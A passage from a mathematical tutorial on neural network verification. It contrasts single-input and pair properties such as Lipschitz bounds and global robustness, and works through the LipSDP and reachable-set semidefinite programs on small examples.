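| Robustness at every input | $\forall x,x':\ \lVert x-x'\rVert\le\varepsilon\Rightarrow\lvert f(x)-f(x')\rvert\le\delta$ | two inputs |
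| Uniqueness for an implicit network | $\forall x,z,z':\ z=\Phi(Wz+Ux+b)$ and $z'=\Phi(Wz'+Ux+b)\Rightarrow z=z'$ | two solutions for one input |

### One bad input

A set is invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves. Checking one step from every state in the set is enough, because the same argument then applies to the new state. For example, suppose the two-neuron network repeatedly takes its own output as input. The interval [0.4, 1] is invariant, since $f$ falls from 0.922 to 0.464 across it. The interval [0.4, 1.1] is not invariant, because the single state 1.1 leaves it in one step, since $f(1.1)\approx0.371$.

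A claim about a reachable set usually means that a set $S$ contains every output. Fazlyab and colleagues state safety as this inclusion, $f(X)\subseteq S$. The claim that $S$ is exactly the set of outputs is stronger, because every $y$ in $S$ must also be the output of some input. Testing finitely many inputs cannot refute this added requirement, since some untested input might still produce $y$, so it is neither a property of single inputs nor a property of pairs.

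### Two free inputs

The two-neuron network violates several of the pair properties. Its output is the same at $x$ and $-x$, so it isn't injective. For example, −1 and 1 both give 0.464. It isn't monotone, because 0 gives 1.023 and 1 gives 0.464. The inputs −1.1 and −1 give 0.371 and 0.464, so the output changes by 0.93 times the change in input, and a Lipschitz bound of 0.9 fails. A bound of $L=1$ holds because the chord slopes of the two neurons lie between 0 and 1 and enter the output with opposite signs.

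Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, write properties of this kind as an incremental quadratic constraint on the whole network:

$$\begin{bmatrix}x-x'\\ f(x)-f(x')\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top}Q_f\begin{bmatrix}x-x'\\ f(x)-f(x')\end{bmatrix}\ge0\qquad\text{for every }x\in X\text{ and }x'\in X' .$$

For a Lipschitz bound, $Q_f$ has the blocks $L^2I$ and $-I$ on its diagonal, so that the form equals $L^2\lVert x-x'\rVert^2-\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert^2$. For monotonicity with one input and one output, $Q_f$ has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it, and the form is twice the product of the two differences. Injectivity is not itself a quadratic inequality, but it follows from a stronger condition that is one:

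$$(x-x')^\top\bigl(f(x)-f(x')\bigr)\ \ge\ m\lVert x-x'\rVert^2\qquad\text{with } m>0 .$$

Two different inputs with the same output would make the left side zero and the right side positive.

An implicit network doesn't compute its hidden vector $z$ layer by layer. Instead, $z$ is the solution of an equation that contains $z$ on both sides, so the network is well defined only if a solution exists and is unique. Uniqueness is a pair property because refuting it takes two solutions. With a single neuron the equation is $z=\varphi(wz+u)$, where $u$ contains the input and the bias. If $z$ and $z'$ both solve it and the slopes of φ lie in [0, 1], then subtracting one equation from the other gives

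$$z-z'=s\,w\,(z-z')\qquad\text{for some } s\in[0,1].$$

For $w<1$ the product $sw$ cannot equal 1, so $z=z'$. For $w=2$ and $u=0$ with tanh there are three solutions, 0 and about ±0.958.

The sector bound [0, 1] doesn't give this result. The cut-off function from the previous section, which equals $v$ for $|v|\le1$ and 0 otherwise, is a counterexample when $w=-0.5$ and $u=1.2$. Both $z=0.8$ and $z=0$ are solutions, because the neuron receives 0.8 and outputs 0.8 in the first case, and receives 1.2 and outputs 0 in the second. When $u=0$, the sector bound is enough to prove uniqueness, because $z=0$ is a known solution and comparing any other solution with it needs only the ratio $\varphi(v)/v$.

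Robustness at every input can't be defined by requiring any two inputs within a distance ε of each other to have the same label. Boetius and Leue point out that this would force the network to give every input the same label, because one can move between any two images in steps shorter than ε, and the label can't change at any step. The definition in the table avoids this by limiting the change in a score instead of the label. Boetius and Leue also formalise a version that adds an extra label for inputs where the network isn't robust. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) compares only pairs in which the network's confidence, meaning its largest softmax probability, is high for at least one input. The label can then change near a decision boundary as long as confidence is low on both sides.

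Two inputs can both be free without being independent, as in monotonicity, which concerns only ordered pairs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) describes two properties that tie the inputs more closely. Non-interference requires any two inputs with the same public coordinates to have the same output, whatever their secret coordinates are. Counterfactual fairness requires the label to stay the same when a fixed rule changes a protected attribute, so the first input determines the second. Although only one vector is then free, counterfactual fairness is still a property of pairs because the network's activations at both inputs are unknown in advance.

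The same is true of universal adversarial perturbations, where an attacker must use one perturbation δ for several images. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, explain why checking the images one at a time isn't enough. Suppose, for a one-dimensional δ, that the network mislabels the first image only if δ > 0.5 and the second only if δ < −0.5. Both separate checks fail, but no single δ makes the network mislabel both images. Proving this requires analyzing the two runs together.

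### One free input and a known reference

Robustness around a known input $x_0$ also compares two points, but we can run the network on $x_0$ beforehand. If the network assigns $x_0$ to class $i$, the property becomes an ordinary condition on the output: for every $x$ within ε of $x_0$, class $i$ has the largest score. Fazlyab and colleagues express this condition as a safe set in the output space.

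One can also work with deviations from $x_0$, using the offset sectors from the previous section. Each neuron's sector is centred at its input and output when the network runs on $x_0$. Only the neuron's current input varies, so this is a pointwise constraint, and a proof for the reference $x_0$ needs nothing stronger. For the two-neuron network and $x_0=0$, the neurons receive −1 and 1. The function tanh lies in the sector [0, 0.82] about each of these points, and both neurons' inputs change by $-x$. With $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the ratios of each neuron's output change to its input change,

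$$f(x)-f(0)=(s_1-s_2)\,x,\qquad s_1,s_2\in[0,\,0.82],$$

so $|f(x)-f(0)|\le0.82\,|x|$ for every $x$. This is not a Lipschitz bound, because the pair −1.1 and −1 has a ratio of 0.93. The best constant for the reference 0 is even smaller, about 0.67, but it doesn't limit pairs that leave out 0.

The sets $X$ and $X'$ determine which kind of property the constraint of Hashemi and colleagues expresses. If both are the same region, the constraint can express a Lipschitz bound on that region. If $X'$ contains a single point, the constraint expresses a fixed-reference property, and Hashemi and colleagues use that case to study stability about a known equilibrium.

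Fixed-reference bounds add up to a Lipschitz bound if one constant works for every reference. Suppose that for every $x_0$ in $X$,

$$\lVert f(x)-f(x_0)\rVert\le L\,\lVert x-x_0\rVert\qquad\text{for every }x\in X .$$

As with sectors and slopes, setting $x_0=x'$ gives the inequality for any pair $x$ and $x'$ in $X$, so $L$ is a Lipschitz bound. The converse is immediate.

The proof fails if the constant may depend on the reference point $x_0$. The function $\sin(x^2)$ has a finite constant at each $x_0$, because its slope is at most $2|x_0|+2$ within a distance of 1 from $x_0$, and further away the outputs differ by at most 2 while the inputs differ by more than 1. But the slope at $x_0=\sqrt{2\pi n}$ is $2\sqrt{2\pi n}$, which grows without limit as the integer $n$ increases, so the function has no Lipschitz bound on the whole line.

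Checking inputs near each reference is enough when $X$ is convex. If the inequality holds with the same $L$ whenever $\lVert x-x_0\rVert\le r$, we can divide the straight line between two distant points into pieces no longer than $r$. On each piece the output changes by at most $L$ times the length of the piece, and adding these bounds gives the Lipschitz bound for the whole distance. This argument needs every point of $X$ as a reference, so checking a thousand test images does not establish the bound for the inputs between them.

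The word "local" is used for both kinds of property. Local robustness usually means that one point is fixed, whereas a local Lipschitz constant lets both points vary within a region. On the interval [−0.2, 0.2], the two-neuron network has a local Lipschitz constant of about 0.25. If one point is fixed at 0, the smallest valid constant on the same interval is about 0.13.

### Which properties imply which

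A Lipschitz bound alone does not restrict where the outputs lie, because adding a constant to $f$ moves every output but leaves the differences between outputs unchanged. If $f(x_0)$ is also known and every $x$ in $X$ lies within a distance $r$ of $x_0$, then every output lies within $Lr$ of $f(x_0)$.

For the two-neuron network with $L=1$, $f(0)=1.023$ and $|x|\le0.2$, the Lipschitz bound gives the interval [0.823, 1.223]. This is almost sixteen times as wide as the true range, about [0.998, 1.023], mainly because the curve is flat near 0, while $L$ must also bound its steepest slope. The fixed-reference constant 0.82 gives a slightly narrower interval, about [0.86, 1.19]. For larger input sets, a Lipschitz bound becomes useless for bounding the output. At $|x|\le10$ it allows outputs up to 11.023, although the pointwise constraint $1-z^2\ge0$ already proved $f(x)\le1.5$ for every $x$.

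A Lipschitz bound $L$ also guarantees that the label stays the same within some distance of any input whose scores are known. Suppose the top score leads every other score by at least $m$. Hashemi and colleagues use the fact that the score vector must then move at least $m/\sqrt2$ before the label can change. The input must therefore move at least $m/(\sqrt2\,L)$. With a lead of 2 and $L=5$, the label cannot change within a distance of 0.28. Fazlyab and colleagues value Lipschitz bounds because one computation covers every test input, whereas a local analysis must be repeated for each one.

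A reachable set does not give a Lipschitz bound. The function $\sin(1000x)$ stays in [−1, 1], but its Lipschitz constant is 1000. Between the inputs 0 and 0.00157, it rises from 0 to 1, an average slope of 637. Replacing 1000 with a larger number can make the slope arbitrarily large without changing the range.

Some pair properties follow from a reachable set. If all outputs lie in [−1, 1], then any two differ by at most 2, so the network satisfies the robustness condition in the table with δ = 2 for every ε. But that bound stays at 2 however close the inputs are. For the same reason, robustness at every input doesn't imply a Lipschitz bound. The function $0.01\sin(1000x)$ satisfies the condition with δ = 0.02 and any ε, yet its Lipschitz constant is 10. A Lipschitz bound $L$, however, always implies the robustness condition with $\delta=L\varepsilon$.

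### Trace properties and hyperproperties

Computer scientists make the same distinction for programs. A trace is the sequence of states in one run. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, define a trace property as a set of traces. A system satisfies it if all the system's traces are in the set, so each trace can be checked on its own. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the system's whole set of traces is one of those sets. Their standard example is the original form of non-interference, which requires that the commands of users with high clearance not affect what users with low clearance observe. Whether one trace is acceptable then depends on which other traces the system has.

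Their version of the sorting test counts the traces needed to show a violation. For a $k$-safety hyperproperty, finite prefixes of at most $k$ traces are enough to show any violation, and no continuation of those traces can undo it. The case $k=1$ is ordinary safety. Terauchi and Aiken introduced the name "2-safety" for properties that two finite traces can refute.

Athavale and colleagues define a feedforward network's trace as the list of values at each layer. The input determines the trace, so a statement about all traces is a statement about all inputs. They classify robustness around a known input as an ordinary safety property and robustness at every input as a 2-safety property, so the single-input properties in the table are 1-safety and the pair properties are 2-safety.

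Some properties take more than two traces to refute, or more than any finite number. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a limit on the mean response time over all runs. No finite collection of slow runs can refute it, because enough fast runs could bring the mean back down. The same is true of a limit on a network's average error over all possible inputs.

Backdoors fall outside both kinds for another reason. A backdoor is a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, that forces a chosen label on every image that carries it. To refute the claim that a network has no backdoor, one must present a trigger and prove that it forces the chosen label on every image. Wurm proved that, when the trigger's values come from a finite list, detecting backdoors in ReLU networks is harder than certifying robustness, under the standard assumption that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse.

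Properties of pairs are not always harder to check than properties of a single input. Wurm shows that, for ReLU networks, checking non-interference, monotonicity or counterfactual fairness is coNP-complete, as is checking an output interval. He describes this as a result about how hard the properties are to check, not about what they mean.

Clarkson and Schneider proved that a k-safety hyperproperty of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of $k$ copies running side by side. For a network $f$, a property of pairs of inputs is therefore a single-input property of the doubled network that maps $(x,x')$ to $(f(x),f(x'))$. However, how much an approximate verifier can prove about this property depends on the constraints that link the two copies.

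Verification software is starting to support properties of pairs. Most tools accept problems in a shared format called VNN-LIB, and version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that users with other problems had to merge several copies of a network into one model file, which kept the solver from reusing what it found about one copy for the others. Version 2.0 lets a query declare a second network as equal to the first, and the paper lists monotonicity and global robustness as uses. When a solver finds a counterexample, it returns a value for every declared input, which for a pair property means two vectors.

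Relational verifiers check properties of several runs of a network. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of them, RaVeN, tracks the difference between two runs through the layers. At an affine layer the bias cancels, so the difference is multiplied by the weight matrix. At a ReLU, let Δv be the difference between the neuron's two inputs and Δz the difference between its two outputs. Δz lies between 0 and Δv, which is the slope restriction [0, 1]. If Δv can have either sign, the possible pairs (Δv, Δz) form two triangles that meet at the origin.

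RaVeN uses linear inequalities, which can describe only convex regions, so it must enclose both triangles in one larger shape. If Δv ranges from −1 to 1, that shape has twice the area of the triangles. At Δv = 0 it allows any Δz from −0.5 to 0.5, although equal inputs must have equal outputs. Fukuda and colleagues remove the excess by treating positive and negative Δv as separate cases. On 817 test problems, their verifier, SABRE, solved more problems and was faster than methods that split on the sign of a neuron's input in a single run. The incremental quadratic constraint $\Delta z(\Delta v-\Delta z)\ge0$ describes the two triangles exactly without separate cases.

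## How the same matrix inequality proves a gain bound or a Lipschitz bound

A Lipschitz bound is a property of pairs, so its proof starts from two runs of the same network. With one hidden layer, the run on the input $x$ is

$$v=W^0x+b^0,\qquad z=\Phi(v),\qquad f(x)=W^1z+b^1,$$

and the run on $x'$ has the same form with primes. Subtracting the second run from the first removes both bias vectors:

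$$\Delta v=W^0\Delta x,\qquad \Delta f=W^1\Delta z .$$

The slope restriction supplies the remaining link, between Δv and Δz. In their Lipschitz paper, Fazlyab and colleagues turned this idea into a semidefinite program, which they named LipSDP.

### The Lipschitz program

Suppose the slopes of φ lie in [α, β], and let $p=\alpha\beta$ and $s=\alpha+\beta$ as before. Let $T$ be a diagonal matrix with one nonnegative weight per neuron. (This is the matrix called Λ earlier; papers on LipSDP write $T$.) The original theorem also allowed weights that link different neurons, and the restriction to diagonal matrices is a correction by Pauli and colleagues. The condition is

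$$M(L^2,T)=\begin{bmatrix}-2p\,W^{0\top}TW^0-L^2I & s\,W^{0\top}T\\[2pt] s\,TW^0 & -2T+W^{1\top}W^1\end{bmatrix}\preceq0 .$$

If it holds for some $T$, then $L$ is a Lipschitz bound. To prove this, multiply the matrix from both sides by the vector (Δx, Δz). The result splits into three terms:

$$\begin{bmatrix}\Delta v\\ \Delta z\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top}\begin{bmatrix}-2pT&sT\\ sT&-2T\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\Delta v\\ \Delta z\end{bmatrix}+\lVert W^1\Delta z\rVert^2-L^2\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2\ \le\ 0 .$$

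The slope restriction makes the first term nonnegative, and the second term is $\lVert\Delta f\rVert^2$, so $\lVert\Delta f\rVert^2\le L^2\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2$. This is the S-procedure again, with the diagonal entries of $T$ as multipliers. Since $M$ is jointly linear in $L^2$ and $T$, a solver can minimise $L^2$ and find the best $T$ at the same time.

A deeper network contributes one constraint per layer. For slopes in [0, 1], with a diagonal matrix $T_k$ for hidden layer $k$ and $x^0=x$, the condition becomes

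$$2\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}(\Delta x^k)^\top T_k\bigl(W^{k-1}\Delta x^{k-1}-\Delta x^k\bigr)+\lVert W^\ell\Delta x^\ell\rVert^2-L^2\lVert\Delta x^0\rVert^2\ \le\ 0$$

for all vectors $\Delta x^0,\dots,\Delta x^\ell$. Each term involves at most two neighbouring layers, so the matrix has nonzero blocks only on its diagonal and directly beside it. The fast methods described below depend on this structure.

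### Solving it by hand

For the two-neuron network, $W^0$ has entries −1 and −1, $W^1=[-1\ \ 1]$, and the slopes of tanh lie in [0, 1]. With weights $t_1$ and $t_2$ the matrix is

$$M=\begin{bmatrix}-L^2&-t_1&-t_2\\ -t_1&1-2t_1&-1\\ -t_2&-1&1-2t_2\end{bmatrix}.$$

Choosing $T=I$ and $L=1$ turns every entry into −1. The matrix is then minus the all-ones matrix, with eigenvalues 0, 0 and −3, and the certificate is a single square:

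$$2\Delta z_1(\Delta v_1-\Delta z_1)+2\Delta z_2(\Delta v_2-\Delta z_2)+(\Delta f)^2-(\Delta x)^2=-(\Delta x+\Delta z_1+\Delta z_2)^2 .$$

The first two terms are nonnegative, so $|\Delta f|\le|\Delta x|$ for every pair of inputs.

The simplest alternative, multiplying the norms of the weight matrices, gives $\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2=2$. This bound is twice as large because it ignores signs. Both neurons receive the same change $-\Delta x$ and neither has a negative slope, so their outputs move in the same direction and partly cancel in $-z_1+z_2$. The norm product also allows for the impossible case in which one output rises while the other falls.

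No choice of weights can prove a bound below 1. At the vector (1, −1, 0) the quadratic form equals

$$-L^2+2t_1+(1-2t_1)=1-L^2 ,$$

which is positive whenever $L<1$, whatever $t_1$ and $t_2$ are. The vector describes a pair of inputs for which the first neuron passes on the whole change and the second passes on nothing. Saturation, which has slopes in [0, 1], makes this happen: with saturation in place of tanh, the network's output is $x+1.5$ between $x=-2$ and $x=0$, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1.

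With tanh the constant is a little smaller. The derivative of the network is

$$f'(x)=\tanh^2(x-1)-\tanh^2(x+1),$$

and its largest absolute value is about 0.933, near $x=\pm1.06$. Pauli and colleagues put the constant at about 1, by comparison with the steepest slope of the cosine that the network imitates. The certified bound is thus about 7% too high.

The missing 7% comes from the biases. The inputs of the two neurons always differ by 2, so when the first neuron receives 0 and has slope 1, the second receives 2 and still has a slope of 0.07. Subtraction cancels the biases, so LipSDP must return a bound that holds for every choice of them. Changing the biases from ∓1 to ∓10 would bring the true constant almost exactly to 1, so 1 is also the best bound for tanh that ignores the biases.

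### The same matrix with values in the vector

Now multiply the same matrix by $(x,z)$ instead of (Δx, Δz). For the algebra to go through, $v$ must equal $W^0x$ and $f(x)$ must equal $W^1z$, so the network may not have biases. The first term is then nonnegative if φ satisfies the sector bound [α, β], and the conclusion is

$$\lVert f(x)\rVert\le L\lVert x\rVert\qquad\text{for every }x .$$

This is a gain bound, which limits the size of the output relative to the size of the input. One input that violates the limit is enough to disprove it. In the appendix of the Lipschitz paper, Fazlyab and colleagues also state the activation constraint in this form, for functions with φ(0) = 0, using the same matrix as for differences.

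One neuron is enough to separate the two readings. Let $f(x)=\varphi(x)$, where φ is the jump function that equals $v$ for $|v|\le1$ and 0 otherwise. Both weights are 1 and the sector is [0, 1], so $T=1$ and $L=1$ give

$$M=\begin{bmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{bmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0 and −2. The matrix inequality holds. With values in the vector it yields $2z(x-z)+z^2-x^2=-(x-z)^2\le0$, which proves $|\varphi(x)|\le|x|$. This is true, since the output is either $x$ or 0.

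With differences in the vector, the same inequality would yield a Lipschitz bound of 1, which is false. For the inputs 1.001 and 1, whose outputs are 0 and 1, the three terms of the proof are

$$2\Delta z(\Delta v-\Delta z)+(\Delta z)^2-(\Delta x)^2=-2.002+1-0.000001=-1.002001 .$$

The total is negative, as the matrix inequality requires. However, the first term is also negative, so we can't conclude anything about the other two. A solver would report success, and checking the eigenvalues would confirm its answer. The mistake is in the assumption about φ, and the matrix does not contain that assumption. The same 2-by-2 matrix is a valid Lipschitz certificate if φ is tanh or ReLU.

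Reading a Lipschitz certificate as a gain bound is also a mistake. For the two-neuron network, the matrix with $L=1$ is a correct Lipschitz certificate, but the gain bound $|f(x)|\le|x|$ fails at $x=0$, where the output is 1.023. The biases cause this failure. Without them, the two neurons would be identical and the output would always be 0, so the gain bound would hold trivially.

If $f(0)=0$, setting $x'=0$ in a Lipschitz bound gives the gain bound with the same $L$, just as a slope restriction gives a sector bound. The jump function shows that the converse is false, since a gain bound doesn't imply a Lipschitz bound.

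In a third reading of the inequality, the vector contains deviations from a known input $x_0$. The biases cancel as they do for a free pair, but the proof needs only the offset sectors about the neurons' values at $x_0$. For the two-neuron network and $x_0=0$, these sectors are [0, 0.82]. With limits 0 and β, choosing $T=I$ and $L=\beta$ turns the quadratic form into $-(\beta\,\Delta x+\Delta z_1+\Delta z_2)^2$. For β = 0.82, the certificate therefore gives $|f(x)-f(0)|\le0.82\,|x|$, the bound found earlier without an SDP. If 0.82 were a limit on all slopes, it would also be a Lipschitz bound. The sigmoid's slopes do all lie in [0, ¼], so the same calculation gives a Lipschitz bound of ¼.

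### The reachable-set program

Gain bounds say little about networks with biases, and most networks have them. The reachable-set program from the safety paper by Fazlyab and colleagues, which they call DeepSDP, keeps the biases by adding the constant 1 to the vector, so that $\xi=(x,z,1)$. For one hidden layer the condition is

$$M_{\text{in}}(P)+M_{\text{mid}}(Q)+M_{\text{out}}(S)\preceq0 .$$

Multiplying by ξ from both sides gives one quadratic form for each matrix:

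$$\eta_1^\top P\,\eta_1+\eta_2^\top Q\,\eta_2+\eta_3^\top S\,\eta_3\ \le\ 0 ,$$

with $\eta_1=(x,1)$, $\eta_2=(v,z,1)$ and $\eta_3=(x,f(x),1)$.

The first form is nonnegative for every $x$ in the input set $X$, and the second is nonnegative because $Q$ is a valid constraint on the activation functions. The third must therefore be at most zero, and $S$ is chosen so that this is the desired output property. The bias vectors enter through $v=W^0x+b^0$ in the second form and $f(x)=W^1z+b^1$ in the third.

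Different input sets need different matrices $P$. A box needs one multiplier per coordinate, each applied to the inequality $(x_i-l_i)(u_i-x_i)\ge0$, which holds exactly when $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. An ellipsoid needs only one multiplier. For a polytope, Fazlyab and colleagues multiply its linear inequalities in pairs. For the output, one choice of $S$ gives $2(c^\top f(x)-d)$, so the program proves $c^\top f(x)\le d$. Minimising $d$ for several directions $c$ produces a polytope that contains the reachable set, and another choice of $S$ produces an enclosing ellipsoid.

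A single neuron with a bias shows all three parts at work. Let $z=\varphi(x+1)$ with $x$ in [−1, 1], and assume only that φ satisfies the sector bound [0, 1]. The goal is $z\le2$. Giving weight ½ to the sector constraint and ½ to the input constraint leads to

$$\tfrac12z(x+1-z)+\tfrac12(1-x^2)+(z-2)=-\tfrac12\bigl[(z-2)^2-(z-2)(x-1)+(x-1)^2\bigr].$$

The bracket has the form $a^2-ab+b^2$, which is never negative, so $z\le2$. In matrix form, for the vector $(x,z,1)$, the three terms on the left are

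$$\begin{bmatrix}0&\tfrac14&0\\[2pt]\tfrac14&-\tfrac12&\tfrac14\\[2pt]0&\tfrac14&0\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}-\tfrac12&0&0\\[2pt]0&0&0\\[2pt]0&0&\tfrac12\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\[2pt]0&0&\tfrac12\\[2pt]0&\tfrac12&-2\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}-\tfrac12&\tfrac14&0\\[2pt]\tfrac14&-\tfrac12&\tfrac34\\[2pt]0&\tfrac34&-\tfrac32\end{bmatrix}\preceq0 .$$

The entries ¼ in the last row and column of the first matrix come from the bias. ReLU reaches the bound at $x=1$, so 2 is the best possible value for this class of functions. The bound also holds for the jump function, which belongs to the class. Its steep chord does not affect the bound because the proof does not use pairs of inputs.

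This certificate has no counterpart for differences between two runs. Subtracting one run from another turns the constant last entry of the vector into $1-1=0$, so the input constraint $1-x^2\ge0$ would become $-(\Delta x)^2\ge0$, which is false for any two different inputs. LipSDP does not use the constant, so biases, input sets and bounds such as $|z|\le1$ cannot enter it directly.

The table sets out what each certificate needs and proves.

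| | LipSDP | LipSDP matrix read with values | Reachable-set SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | (Δx, Δz) | (x, z) | (x, z, 1) |
| Data | weights, slope limits | weights, sector limits | weights, biases, input set, output goal |
| Assumption on the network | slopes in [α, β]; any biases | sector [α, β]; no biases | any valid quadratic constraints on $(v,z,1)$ |
| Conclusion | ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair | ‖f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x‖ for every x | the output goal, for every x in the input set |

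### The results of 2019

Fazlyab and colleagues first tested LipSDP on an ordinary computer with 16 GB of memory. For networks with one hidden layer, the version with a free weight for each neuron took 5 seconds at 500 neurons and 735 seconds at 3,000. A cheaper version has one weight per layer, so that each $T_k$ is a multiple of the identity, and it took 473 seconds at 3,000 neurons. (For the two-neuron network the cheaper version loses nothing, because the optimal $T$ is the identity.)

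Their largest network had 50,000 neurons, in 500 hidden layers of 100, and computing its bound took about 12 minutes. They split the network into five-layer pieces, bounded each piece separately and multiplied the bounds, rather than solving one program for the whole network. The product is a valid bound, but it ignores any cancellation between consecutive pieces.

On classifiers of handwritten digits with five hidden layers, LipSDP gave smaller bounds than the two earlier methods they compared it with. They also report that their bounds almost coincide with the true Lipschitz constants, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Their benchmark was the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, $\lVert W^\ell\cdots W^0\rVert$, which they treat as a lower bound on the true constant. It is the Lipschitz constant of the network with the identity as its activation function. As the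 identity has slope 1, LipSDP with limits 0 and 1 can never return less than this number. The network's true constant can be lower, however. For example,

$$\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)=x$$

has a Lipschitz constant of 1, whereas the product of its weight matrices is 2. LipSDP returns 2 as well. The slope restriction allows both neurons to pass on the full change, although two ReLUs with inputs $x$ and $-x$ are never on together. A bound close to the benchmark therefore shows that LipSDP loses little beyond what the slope restriction already gives away, and it leaves open how far the bound lies from the true constant.

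Fazlyab and colleagues also tested the reachable-set program, described earlier, on deeper ReLU networks. With five hidden layers, their bound averaged 218.8, compared with 266.3 for an earlier semidefinite relaxation and 3,004.9 for linear programming, and took 165 seconds to compute. They also used the program to prove that a set is invariant for a system with two state variables that would be unstable without control. The controller was a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons. The set is a box in which both variables lie between −0.65 and 0.65, and every state in the box stays in it after one step. The proof bounds the reachable set after that step, so it needs no constraint on pairs of trajectories.

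### Lipschitz programs in 2025 and 2026

LipSDP is still the standard starting point. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls semidefinite programming a leading efficient method for verifying Lipschitz bounds and for training networks that respect them, and lists several exact methods that need exponential time. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) presents LipSDP as its convex relaxation method, though it uses the set of multipliers from Lemma 1 of the original paper, a set that also includes weights linking neurons.

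The main difficulty is still size. Abdeen and colleagues state that the semidefinite step in their training method scales with the cube of the number of neurons, which is enough to rule out large networks. The times from 2019 roughly fit this, since six times as many neurons took 141 times as long, a little less than cubic growth. With layers of fixed width, computation time grows only polynomially with depth, because the number of neurons is proportional to depth and interior-point solvers need only polynomial time for a given accuracy. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) are therefore too pessimistic when they write in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* that the growth is exponential in depth.

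*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, a recent paper, tests networks with 50 neurons per layer in a feedback loop. Its most accurate method solves a semidefinite program that contains the whole LipSDP matrix. On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, this program could be solved for 60 layers (3,000 neurons) but ran out of memory at 80. In 2019, the largest network that Fazlyab and colleagues handled without splitting it also had 3,000 neurons, and they used the same solver and the same amount of memory.

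Progress has come from avoiding the large program by using the block structure to work through the network layer by layer. With $T_1$ fixed, eliminating Δx gives a smaller matrix that summarises the first layer's effect on the second. Repeating this step carries the summary forward to the output. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that the large matrix inequality holds if and only if every small one in the sequence does.

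ECLipsE can give a larger bound than LipSDP because it fixes each $T_k$ by solving a small SDP that contains the summary of the earlier layers and the next weight matrix, but none of the later ones. Its computation time therefore grows linearly with depth. A faster variant replaces the small SDP with a formula. The two-neuron network has only one hidden layer, so the small SDP is the full problem and gives a bound of 1. The formula gives $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, which is still below the norm product of 2.

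The first version of ECLipsE required the lower slope limit to be 0, while the 2025 version allows separate limits for every neuron. The 2025 version guarantees that each step has a solution only if the two limits do not have opposite signs, so the guarantee doesn't cover SiLU, which has slopes of both signs. Xu and Sivaranjani misprint the constants for leaky ReLU with slope γ on the negative side, giving the product of the limits as $(\gamma+1)/2$ instead of γ. The printed values would make the constraint false for two positive inputs, but their algorithm uses the limits themselves. On small input regions they obtain tighter bounds by narrowing the slope limits, which combines facts about single inputs with constraints on pairs.

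The 2026 feedback experiments show how much accuracy is lost in exchange for speed. The figures below are bounds on the loop's incremental gain, which compares the difference between two output signals with the difference between their inputs. They are not Lipschitz constants, but each was computed from a Lipschitz bound for the network, and a tighter Lipschitz bound gives a smaller figure.

| Lipschitz method | What it solves | Gain bound, 100 layers | Gain bound, 5,000 layers |
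|---|---|---|---|
| EP-LipSDP | an eigenvalue problem with the same optimum as LipSDP | 7.35 | out of memory |
| ECLipsE | one small SDP per layer | 7.67 | more than an hour |
| ECLipsE-GC | a formula per layer | 9.47 | 7.61 |
| ECLipsE-SN | a formula per layer | 14.74 | 10.61 |

The columns cover different networks, so bounds can be compared only within a column. At 100 layers, ECLipsE's bound is within 5% of the one from the method that reaches LipSDP's optimum, while the two formulas give bounds 29% and 101% higher. Only formula-based methods handled 5,000 layers (250,000 neurons).

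Separating the layers completely loses LipSDP's improvement over the norm product. Abdeen and colleagues split LipSDP into independent problems, one for each layer, assuming that no activation function has a slope steeper than 1. The optimal value for each layer is then the square of its weight matrix's norm, so multiplying these values and taking the square root gives the norm product. For the two-neuron network, this bound is again 2, because the cancellation between the neurons shows up only when a constraint involves both weight matrices.

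## Constraints that hold for one input but fail for differences

ReLU and tanh have slopes in [0, 1], so the slope restriction gives a valid constraint on differences for every neuron. Both functions also satisfy other quadratic constraints at each input, but many of those become false when differences replace the values. Fazlyab and colleagues overlooked this in the LipSDP paper, and the variant they described as the most accurate can return a Lipschitz bound of almost zero for a network that is far from constant.

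### ReLU at one input and at two

Every ReLU neuron with input $v$ and output $z$ satisfies $z\ge0$, $z\ge v$ and $z(v-z)=0$. Vahedi Noori and colleagues call these properties positivity, positive complement and complementarity. For two neurons in the same run, the four numbers $z_1$, $z_2$, $z_1-v_1$ and $z_2-v_2$ are all nonnegative, so the product of any two is nonnegative.

The table replaces the values in each statement with differences and gives a pair of inputs that violates the new statement. When a statement involves two neurons, the inputs are vectors.

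| Holds for every input | Same statement about differences | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| z(v − z) = 0 | Δz(Δv − Δz) = 0 | 1 and −1: left side is 1 |
| z ≥ 0 | Δz ≥ 0 | −1 and 1: Δz = −1 |
| z ≥ v | Δz ≥ Δv | 1 and −1: Δz = 1, Δv = 2 |
| z₁z₂ ≥ 0 | Δz₁Δz₂ ≥ 0 | (1, 0) and (0, 1): product is −1 |
| (z₁ − v₁)(z₂ − v₂) ≥ 0 | (Δz₁ − Δv₁)(Δz₂ − Δv₂) ≥ 0 | (−1, 0) and (0, −1): product is −1 |
| z₁(z₂ − v₂) ≥ 0 | Δz₁(Δz₂ − Δv₂) ≥ 0 | (1, 0) and (0, −1): product is −1 |

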